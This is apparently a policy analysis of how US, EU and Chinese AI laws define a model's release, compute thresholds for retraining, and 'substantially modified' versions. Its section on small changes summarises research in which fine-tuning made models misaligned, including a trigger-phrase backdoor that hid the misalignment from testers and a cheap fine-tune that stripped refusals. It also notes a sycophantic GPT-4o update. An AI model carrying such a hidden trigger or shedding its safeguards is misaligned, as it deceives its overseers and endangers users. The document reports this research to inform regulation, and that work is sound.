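The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses almost the same definition as California, with the same exception, and requires a report at the same point. A large developer that fails to publish one faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The current text became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Unlike SB 53, the Act expressly applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

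An earlier version of the bill was stricter. In the text published by the New York State Senate in 2025, "deploy" meant "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, except as "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as training and evaluation. The developer's own use would have counted unless the exception covered it. The exception was also harder to abuse because it depended on what was reasonably necessary, while the current wording depends on the developer's main purpose. A court would usually find that a developer didn't need to give a million people access to a model in order to evaluate it.

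California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "deploy".

### Service to the public in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company that supplies a model only to a few business partners can therefore fall outside the Measures, however capable the model is.

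Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The filing rules come from an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. Providers must file within ten working days of starting the service and update the filing within ten working days of any change to the filed information.

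China requires providers to refile when the details they filed change. Those details include the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. Swapping in a new checkpoint would leave most of them unchanged. It could make the self-assessment out of date, and a cautious company might refile for that reason, but the regulation does not expressly require providers to report new weights.

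A trigger based on supply to the public is reasonable for the Chinese rules, because they are largely about what content reaches the population and a private preview spreads little content. It is a poor choice for a law about cyberattacks, where one well-equipped customer may pose more risk than a million ordinary users.

### Three launches

Applying these laws to actual launches makes their differences clearer. The exercise is partly hypothetical, because some of the laws were not in force on the dates below and the developers did not offer these models to the public in mainland China. It also assumes that each model was large enough for the laws to cover it.

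Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. Developers and paying subscribers to Google's chatbot could use it that day, and free users got access within the week. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a model card because it regarded the release as experimental. Google published the card in mid-April and declared the model generally available in June.

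Google's model card was three weeks late if first supply is the trigger, and two months early if general availability is. Under the EU definition, the label Google gave the model should make no difference, because Google supplied it for use in the course of its business and supply free of charge counts. The release date was therefore 25 March, as long as people in the EU had access then. Using the June date instead would not have changed Google's deadline, because both months fall before August 2025.

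Under SB 53's wording, Google could have argued that it gave people access mainly to collect feedback and improve the model. That argument seems weak for subscribers who paid for the chatbot and used the model for their own work. It became weaker in early April, when Google began charging API customers for a "preview" whose name carried the same snapshot date, 03-25, as the experimental version. Still, it is not absurd, and a company facing a penalty would certainly make it.

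In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic published a system card at the same time but did not make the model generally available. The selected organisations were third parties, and they were using Mythos to evaluate their software rather than helping Anthropic to evaluate Mythos. That looks like deployment under SB 53, even though the model was called a preview.

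Whether the preview counted as a release in the EU depends on where the partners used it. Article 3 sets no minimum number of customers, so a single European one could be enough. Most of the initial partners that Anthropic named were American companies, but many large American companies have engineers in Europe. It is uncertain whether giving access to an employee in Dublin, under a contract signed in California, is supply on the Union market. A regulator would need the contracts and access records to decide, so the definition loses much of the simplicity that makes it attractive. Under a rule triggered by public availability, like China's, the preview would not have been a release.

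OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra more conventionally, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. It said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get the model over the following days. Under SB 53, the latest plausible release date is 3 September, or earlier if any outside organisation was already using Astra for its own work. If release meant public availability, the date would be slightly later, but a few days hardly matter for a duty to publish a report.

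| Model | First supply to a third party (SB 53 and RAISE wording) | First supply on the EU market | First service to the public (China's wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, unless the testing exception applies | 25 March 2025, if people in the EU had access | 25 March 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026, if any customer was in the EU | Not triggered by the preview |
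| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 at the latest | 3 September 2026 or soon after | Shortly after 3 September 2026 |

These dates come from interpreting the legal texts. No regulator appears to have published a formal decision on when any of the three models was released.

### What escapes, and the replies

The largest gap in this definition is that it does not cover changes made after the first supply. GPT-4o had been on the market for almost a year when an OpenAI update made it sycophantic. A rule that used only this definition would not have covered that update or the other confirmed changes described in the previous section, unless it counted new weights as a new model.

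Access can also become more dangerous while the model stays the same. OpenAI planned to loosen Astra's cyber safeguards for some users after launch. Those users would get help that Astra refused at launch, though its release date would already have passed.

A developer could even exploit this definition. Under a 60-day minimum interval between releases, it could launch a weak, early checkpoint under the name of its next model, then replace it with the finished model two weeks later. The replacement would not start a new waiting period because the first supply happened on launch day. Companies have commercial reasons not to launch weak models, but a strict interval would give them a reason to do so.

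Defenders of the definition can reply that nobody proposes to use it alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require a report for a "substantially modified version", and the Commission's guidelines address later versions of a model. This reply is fair, but it weakens the original case for the definition, because a law that also tests later changes no longer has a single date that anyone with an account can check. Much of the difficulty then lies in applying the test for later changes.

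Access labelled as testing is easier to deal with. A developer that runs an A/B test on a million users can plausibly claim that its primary purpose is to evaluate the model. Legislators could limit the exception to a fixed number of testers for a fixed period, require the testers to know what they are testing, and exclude anyone who pays. Alternatively, New York could return to its earlier "reasonably necessary" wording. A limit of a few thousand testers would exclude tests on the general public from the exception without discouraging outside safety testing, which usually needs dozens or hundreds of experts.

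Private previews weaken the case for this definition, which relies on outsiders being able to see when a model becomes available. Customers under a confidentiality agreement will not announce it. Legislators could require the developer to record the date each model first reached an outside user and to state it in the launch report. SB 53 already comes close to this, and its drafters would only need to define "release date" as the date of first deployment.

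Use inside the company mostly doesn't count as release either, since no outsider receives anything. Product law is a little unclear on this point. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation*, a guide for makers of nonwoven fabrics, reproduces the general rule that goods made for one's own use are not placed on the market unless the relevant legislation covers them. But Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's commentary, noted that an example in the 2022 Blue Guide seems to treat supplying products to one's own employees as placing them on the market. For AI models, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued from recital 97 that a model built into a company's internal systems generally comes within the Act. The Commission treats internal use as covered when the process is essential to providing a service to third parties or affects people's rights.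 A developer that uses a model only to help build the next one could argue that this use meets neither condition.

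## Defining a new model by the computing power used to change it

A definition based on first supply does not establish whether a developer creates a new model by retraining one that customers already use. A law could resolve this by measuring the computing power, or compute, used to make the change and treating the result as a new model if that compute exceeds a threshold. The EU proposed such a test for developers in April 2025 and dropped it three months later, but kept a version for other firms that modify a developer's model. California's SB 1047 also included a compute test.

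### The case for counting

Regulators count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, and 10²⁵ FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros of them. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a simple way to estimate the total:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the fraction of that speed they reach. One worked example is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. If the chips run at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is about 6.5×10²³ FLOP.

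A developer knows most of these figures before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. It can work out in advance whether a planned update will cross a threshold, and prepare the paperwork while the model trains. It can't do that with a test based on capability, because it won't know how an update has changed the model until it has trained and tested the new version.

An inspector can also check the computing power figure against chip logs and cloud bills. Customers can't, so this test lacks one advantage of the first-supply definition, which uses a date that anyone with an account can confirm.

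The remaining argument is that a compute test leaves small firms alone. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records uses a minute fraction of the compute that went into the original. Under the EU's current threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, firms that modify a model take on a provider's duties "only in exceptional circumstances". (A provider, in the AI Act, is roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the market.)

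The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed the test. In its April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, it called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but preferred it because benchmarks were still too immature to support reliable legal criteria.

### The April draft

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

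The AI Office proposed to separate "distinct models" from "model versions". A large pre-training run, the long initial run that gives a model its general abilities, would always produce a distinct model. A developer's later modification would produce one only if it used more than a third of the compute that puts a model in the relevant tier. The draft set the entry point at 10²² FLOP for the lower tier, and the systemic-risk tier began at 10²⁵, so the thresholds for modifications were roughly 3×10²¹ FLOP for the general duties and 3×10²⁴ for the systemic-risk duties. A modification between these two thresholds would therefore create a distinct model for the general duties but only a new version for the systemic-risk duties.

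A distinct model needed its own documentation, training-data summary and risk assessment. For a new version, the developer had to update the existing documents and might also have to do a new risk assessment.

The lower threshold was very low for a large developer. For a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, it was about 0.001% of the original compute. A company that retrained such a model every month could have had a dozen legally distinct models by the end of the year, and its customers would have had trouble telling most of them apart.

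### The July guidelines

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after placing it on the market. No amount of later training by the developer therefore makes it a new model. According to Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, this is a change from the draft, under which a developer's own modifications could create a new model.

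The Commission's stated reason was that models are hard to tell apart, because developers train one model on another's outputs (distillation), store weights at lower precision (quantisation) and merge the weights of several models. It therefore interpreted "model" broadly. It did not separately explain why it had dropped the compute test for developers, but that test is less necessary under the life-cycle rule, which requires risk assessment to continue throughout the cycle.

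The rule stops a developer from escaping its duties by calling an update a minor version, since the duties apply to every version. But it is little help in deciding when a new model has been released. If a law required 60 days between new models and used the EU's concept of a model, a developer could post-train the same base for two years and ship a much stronger product every two weeks without ever triggering the 60-day wait.

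It could also let heavily retrained models benefit from the AI Act's transition period for older models. The guidelines appear to treat a model launched in July 2025 and heavily retrained in 2026 as the same model, so it would keep the 2027 deadline.

A developer whose model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP must still count the compute used throughout the model's life cycle, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

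### The one-third test for other firms

The European Commission kept a compute test for what it calls downstream modifiers, firms other than the original developer that change its model. Such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

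The April draft set the threshold at a third of a fixed number in the law, while the July threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for the systemic-risk duties rose about thirtyfold, from about 3×10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The guidelines justify the relative threshold with an approximation that researchers commonly use for large language models:

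C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose a developer trains a model with P parameters (in practice, the weights) on D tokens, and another firm trains it further on d tokens. The original compute is 6PD and the modification is 6Pd, so the size of the model cancels out and the ratio of the modification to the original is d/D. For ordinary training, then, the second firm exceeds the one-third threshold if it uses more than a third as much data as the first. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the second firm would need more than 5 trillion, which is more text than almost any firm adapting a model will have.

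The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the criterion and described it as mainly forward-looking. A firm whose modification meets it has limited general duties, which cover only the modification and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm has all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

A firm that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold for the relevant tier instead. For models with systemic risk, that is about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the old figure. So customers of a developer that keeps its compute secret can face a much stricter test than customers of one that publishes it.

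It may also be unclear who made the change. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer supplies the data, while the developer trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. If that makes the developer the modifier, the change falls within the original life cycle and the one-third test does not apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* concludes that it remains uncertain in practice when a modifier becomes a provider.

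### California's fixed threshold

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set fixed thresholds. Until 2027 it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Unlike the July guidelines, the bill would have applied this test regardless of who did the fine-tuning.

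For the smallest covered model, 3×10²⁵ is 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the EU's third. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it is 3 per cent. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter relative to the original compute as models grow, while the EU's threshold stays at a third and so permits more retraining for larger models.

SB 1047 still applied to models fine-tuned with less computing power than its threshold. It called them "covered model derivatives" and prohibited the developer from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom nevertheless criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

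### Two updates to one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP and placed it on the EU market. The developer then uses 3×10²³ FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of the original compute, on a behaviour update to change the model's tone and make it refuse fewer harmless requests. Later, the developer uses 3×10²⁵ FLOP, or 10 per cent of the original compute, on reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. These figures are invented because companies rarely publish the compute used for an update.

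| Rule | Behaviour update, 3×10²³ FLOP | Reinforcement learning run, 3×10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April draft, general duties | Distinct model | Distinct model |
| April draft, systemic-risk duties | New version of the same model | Distinct model |
| July guidelines, change by the developer | Same model | Same model |
| July guidelines, change by another firm that knows the original compute | Firm does not become a provider | Firm does not become a provider |
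| July guidelines, change by another firm that cannot estimate the original compute | Firm does not become a provider | Firm becomes provider of a model with systemic risk |
| SB 1047 | Covered model derivative | New covered model |

The behaviour update uses about 100 times the draft's threshold for general duties but a tenth of its threshold for systemic-risk duties. The reinforcement learning run exceeds both. The draft set the same thresholds for other firms, so whether a change counted would have depended little on who made it.

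Under the July text, the model still counts as the same model after the developer's changes. Another firm would become a provider only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to change the model, and the larger change uses less than a third of that. But a firm that can't estimate the original compute would become a provider by doing the reinforcement learning run, which uses about nine times the fallback threshold.

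The result under SB 1047 also depends on cost. At the speed in the Commission's H100 example, the larger run would take about 17 million chip-hours. It would cost more than $10 million at any price above 60 cents per chip-hour, so it would almost certainly qualify if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning.

### Ways around the count

Under the April draft, a developer could have split its reinforcement learning run into ten runs of 3×10²⁴ FLOP, each just under the systemic-risk threshold of 3.3×10²⁴. The draft did not state clearly whether successive modifications add up. Legislators could close this loophole by applying the threshold to the total compute used since the last full assessment. California's SB 53 already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10²⁶-operation threshold for frontier models.

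Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is harder to deal with. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. A developer could spend 10²⁷ FLOP training a model that it never releases, use that model to generate training data for the one its customers use, and count only the compute used to generate the data and train on it. The exclusion is understandable, since otherwise the compute for one large model would be counted again for every small model it helped to train. But it means that an update with a low compute count can transfer skills that took far more compute to develop.

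The July text also seems to have opened a gap that the AI Office's draft had closed. Suppose a model is trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk line, and a modification using 2×10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1×10²⁵. If the original developer makes the change, it must notify the Commission. If another firm makes it, the modification is only 22 per cent of the original compute, so that firm probably doesn't become a provider, and the original developer's own model remains below the line. Under the draft, the two amounts would have been added together and the second firm would have been responsible. Under the July guidelines, the Commission would have to find the change significant despite the low percentage, or designate the model as having systemic risk.

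The count is also inexact, because providers may report an estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A firm that modified the model in the example could honestly report 8×10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold of 10²⁶, when the true figure was 1.04×10²⁶.

### Small changes that alter behaviour

These are mostly drafting problems. A more basic problem is that the test assumes a change made with little compute carries little new risk, and there is good evidence against this.

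Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to grade the answers. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

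The control experiments make the result persuasive. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered, and a count of operations cannot measure that.

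In another version, the researchers inserted the flaws only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

The 20 per cent figure is for eight questions that the researchers had selected, but the rate was about 6 per cent on a larger set that they had fixed in advance. The effect was also weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, at about 5 per cent on the selected questions.

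The compute can be estimated for the open model, which has about 32 billion parameters. If each of the 6,000 examples were 500 tokens long, which is a generous guess, the training data would come to 3 million tokens. The Commission's formula then gives 6 × 32 billion × 3 million, or about 6×10¹⁷ FLOP. The lowest threshold in the April draft was more than 5,000 times higher. Even if the examples were ten times as long, the compute would still be far below that threshold.

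Later experiments made the effect easier to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used data such as bad medical advice and obtained misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The method worked in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a misaligned model. This is reassuring about repairs, but it is also further evidence that a tiny amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour, for better or worse.

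Removing safeguards can cost even less. Qi and colleagues (2023) spent less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API, and the model then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused.

A developer can make a model worse without meaning to, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, and other firms fine-tune models for many different reasons. These cases weaken a possible defense of the compute test, which is that these researchers chose bad data and a developer would not train on insecure code on purpose, although most developers usually would not.

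A better objection is that these experiments changed how the models behaved without making them more capable. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", so a model that behaves worse is not necessarily riskier in the Act's sense. On that reading, the AI Office could reasonably assume, as it did in April 2025, that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. But the objection has limits, because if ten examples are enough to make a capable model help with a cyberattack it previously refused to assist, the public is in more danger even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

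### Cheap gains in capability

Training that uses little compute can also increase capability. In a study published by the research group Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including fine-tuning it to use tools and prompting it to reason in steps. They estimated that, for most techniques, matching the gain on a relevant benchmark through more pre-training would have taken more than five times the original compute, and for some more than twenty times. The fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. The gains were mostly on tasks that suited each technique, so a model that improves this much on one benchmark may not improve on others.

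DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for example, used reinforcement learning to train the base version of its V3 model to reason, rewarding correct final answers. It reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. This took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million used for V3. Chip-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP, but the share of FLOP would have to be about nine times higher to reach the EU's threshold of one third.

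Few people would call the model the same product after that training. Under the life-cycle rule it would still be the same model, and if another firm had done the training, it would have fallen below the one-third threshold.

A developer can also improve a model's answers without any training, by using more compute when the model runs. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it reported a score of 74 per cent on the same competition with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83 per cent, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. The weights of o1 were identical in all three cases, so a test based on training compute would show no change. The reduction in GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 was the same kind of change, except that it decreased the compute used to run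 the model.

Compute is still useful as a trigger. A run of 3×10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, and a company that pays for one expects to get a noticeably different model. A high count is therefore a good reason to impose a duty, and the developer can predict the count before the run begins. But a law that exempts every low-compute update would exempt some of the ones that matter most, because a low count is poor evidence that nothing important has changed.

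## Defining release as a substantial modification

Some of the updates that change a model most use very little computing power. A law can cover these updates by defining a new release directly by how much the developer has changed the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes this approach. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

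### An undefined phrase

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "affiliate", but not "substantially modified". The legislative analyses don't define it either. One California Legislature analysis just repeats the phrase. In another, from July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain what they do.

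The omission therefore looks deliberate. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A law-firm summary, Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), treats this as a duty to define the phrase. The developer must comply with its own framework, so the test it writes is binding.

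One weakness of this arrangement is that only developers with annual revenue above $500 million need a framework. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a report for a substantially modified model, but it can decide case by case what counts as substantial, without telling anyone how it decides.

Second, a developer can rewrite its test. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" either. A company could arguably loosen its test, ship an update the next day, and publish the looser test four weeks later.

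California does not appear to have amended the phrase or issued guidance on it in 2026. The codified text in force since 1 January has the same wording as the bill, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The state must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These reviews are unlikely to clarify the phrase, because they concern which models and developers the law covers.

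New York copied the phrase from California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original RAISE Act required no launch report and that the amended act's requirement mirrors California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that New York also copied the requirement that developers explain in their frameworks how they apply the phrase.

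The important difference between the two states is who can clarify "substantially modified." A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and could presumably define the term without new legislation. A developer that operates in both states might well follow New York's definition everywhere to avoid maintaining two. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, so developers may also have to consider a third state's interpretation.

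### The case for leaving it open

An open standard such as "substantially modified" can cover changes that legislators did not foresee. For example, any sensible reading of it would almost certainly cover the training that taught DeepSeek's V3 base model to reason, which the EU's one-third test would miss.

The standard also excludes updates that take a lot of computing power but don't make a model more dangerous, as might happen when a developer updates a model's knowledge of the news. It excludes minor repairs too. If OpenAI had to publish a risk report each time it fixed a fault in how a model processes images, people would soon stop reading the reports.

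Anthropic argued for this kind of flexibility when it published its SB 53 compliance framework, calling for transparency standards to be "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge". Its proposal for a federal law would have developers update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", which repeats California's phrase, also without defining it. In a later proposal, Anthropic (2026) used a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to help decide which developers a law should cover, but noted that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

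Companies have an obvious interest in a standard that they get to interpret, but the argument for it can still be right. Many good laws rely on words like "reasonable", which courts have given a fairly settled meaning over many cases. That process takes years, though, and a dispute about whether an update was substantial could easily continue after the model has been retired.

Because "substantial modification" is vague, it is much better suited to a duty to report than to a duty to wait. Publishing a report takes little extra work for a company that already writes system cards, and SB 53 accepts a system card as the report, so a developer in doubt can just publish. If a substantial modification instead triggered a minimum interval of 60 days, a developer in doubt would have two months of sales at stake, and so a strong reason to conclude that its update was not substantial.

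### Which changes count, and whose

"Substantially" could refer to several things, such as what the model can do, how it behaves, or how much risk it poses. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, which could mean that a change is substantial only if it affects that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the transparency report must also list the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of these have little to do with catastrophe, so "substantially" may cover other changes too.

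One workable reading is that a developer has substantially modified a model when the last report on it is no longer accurate in some important respect. Adding video output would make the report's list of output types wrong, and a large improvement in hacking ability would make its summary of risk assessments wrong. Correcting a typo in the system prompt would affect neither. SB 53 does not require this reading, but it ties the phrase "substantially modified" to a report that a regulator can look up.

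Even this reading would probably exclude the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, if SB 53 had been in force and had covered the model. The update did not change the model's languages, output types or intended uses, and flattery is far from catastrophic as the law defines it.

An earlier California law on training data, AB 2013 (2024), applies to "substantial modifications" of generative AI systems and does define the term. It means updates that materially change a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The GPT-4o update fits that definition fairly well. A court might borrow the definition for SB 53, although the two laws have different purposes and "materially" is not much clearer than "substantially".

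Before SB 53 passed, *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, raised the question "modified by whom?" A developer that publishes its model's weights may never learn that an outsider has retrained them. The post argued that the bill appeared to make the original developer responsible anyway, and proposed adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated third parties.

The enacted text has no such sentence, but the worry seems exaggerated. The duty applies to a developer before or when it deploys the modified version, and it does not deploy a version that somebody else made and distributed. The more realistic problem is that nobody has to report on that version. Whoever modified the model is a "frontier developer" only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, and someone who removes the safeguards from an open model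 with a day of fine-tuning uses far less.

### The developer interprets the phrase first

SB 53 relies on developers to write down their tests for when a model has been "substantially modified", but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, contains no such test. The nearest passage concerns models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI commits to updating its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do.

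That would be a decent test for California too, except for the timing. OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate" after completing a risk assessment, while SB 53 requires the report by the time the developer deploys the modified model. OpenAI could keep its European promise and still update the report weeks after customers in California started using the new version.

OpenAI also writes that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs updating. xAI's framework of June 2026 has an almost identical passage (xAI, 2026). Both companies say "may", so neither has committed to testing every update.

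An episode from before SB 53 shows how a developer might use this freedom. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to API customers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card. Yet by OpenAI's own figures the model solved 54.6 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, against 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model introduced no new modalities and did not surpass o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in intelligence.

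This reason has some merit, because if OpenAI had already tested and released a more capable model, GPT-4.1 probably added little to what a malicious user could do. But OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its best model, and by that standard a developer would only have to report on its most capable model. It could change all its other models without a report, including the ones most people use. A less capable model can also have weaker safeguards than the best one, and a comparison of intelligence doesn't measure that difference.

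OpenAI could not rely on that reason in the same form under SB 53, which defines a frontier model by training compute, whether or not the developer has a better model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it. If it did, OpenAI would have had to publish a report unless it could argue that GPT-4.1 was neither a new model nor a substantially modified one. That would be difficult to argue for a product with a new name and such a large improvement at programming.

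The first public dispute under SB 53, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its own framework. On the group's reading, a High rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before launch.

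OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had stated that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect measures.

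Critics rejected both the reading and the tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that if the framework really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General, whose office enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed.

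This dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. Nobody questioned that GPT-5.3-Codex was a release, and OpenAI published a system card for it. The dispute is still useful evidence about "substantially modified" because it shows what happens when a law makes a company's own unclear document binding. OpenAI interpreted the wording, acted on its interpretation and published it on launch day, so everyone else could only object afterwards.

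The Midas Project could compare a published framework with a published system card. But when a developer decides that an update is not substantial, it publishes no report, and outsiders may not know it made a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the law because enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these sources for this part of the law, since employees know about the update and SB 53 protects them if they report a violation.

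SB 53 also gives some protection to a developer that misjudges an update in good faith. It prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Although the exemption doesn't excuse a missing report, it makes it safer for a company to claim compliance based on a generous reading of its own test.

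Legislators could amend the law to require developers to keep a short, dated record of every change to a deployed frontier model, including the reason for not treating a change as substantial, and to hand it over on request. Developers could still fix small faults without publishing anything, and the Attorney General would have records to check if a developer seemed to have misclassified a change.

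### The same weights with different safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. It is unclear whether they are one model or two under SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and training produces the weights, so by that definition they are one model with two names. But the law's underlying definition of an AI model is an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs, and a filter that blocks some of those outputs could easily be part of such a system.

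The required contents of the report support the second view. A developer must state the general restrictions on using the model, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A filter that stops a model from writing malware affects both, so a report that was accurate for Fable could be misleading about Mythos. A single system card could still describe both products, because SB 53 allows the report to be part of a larger document.

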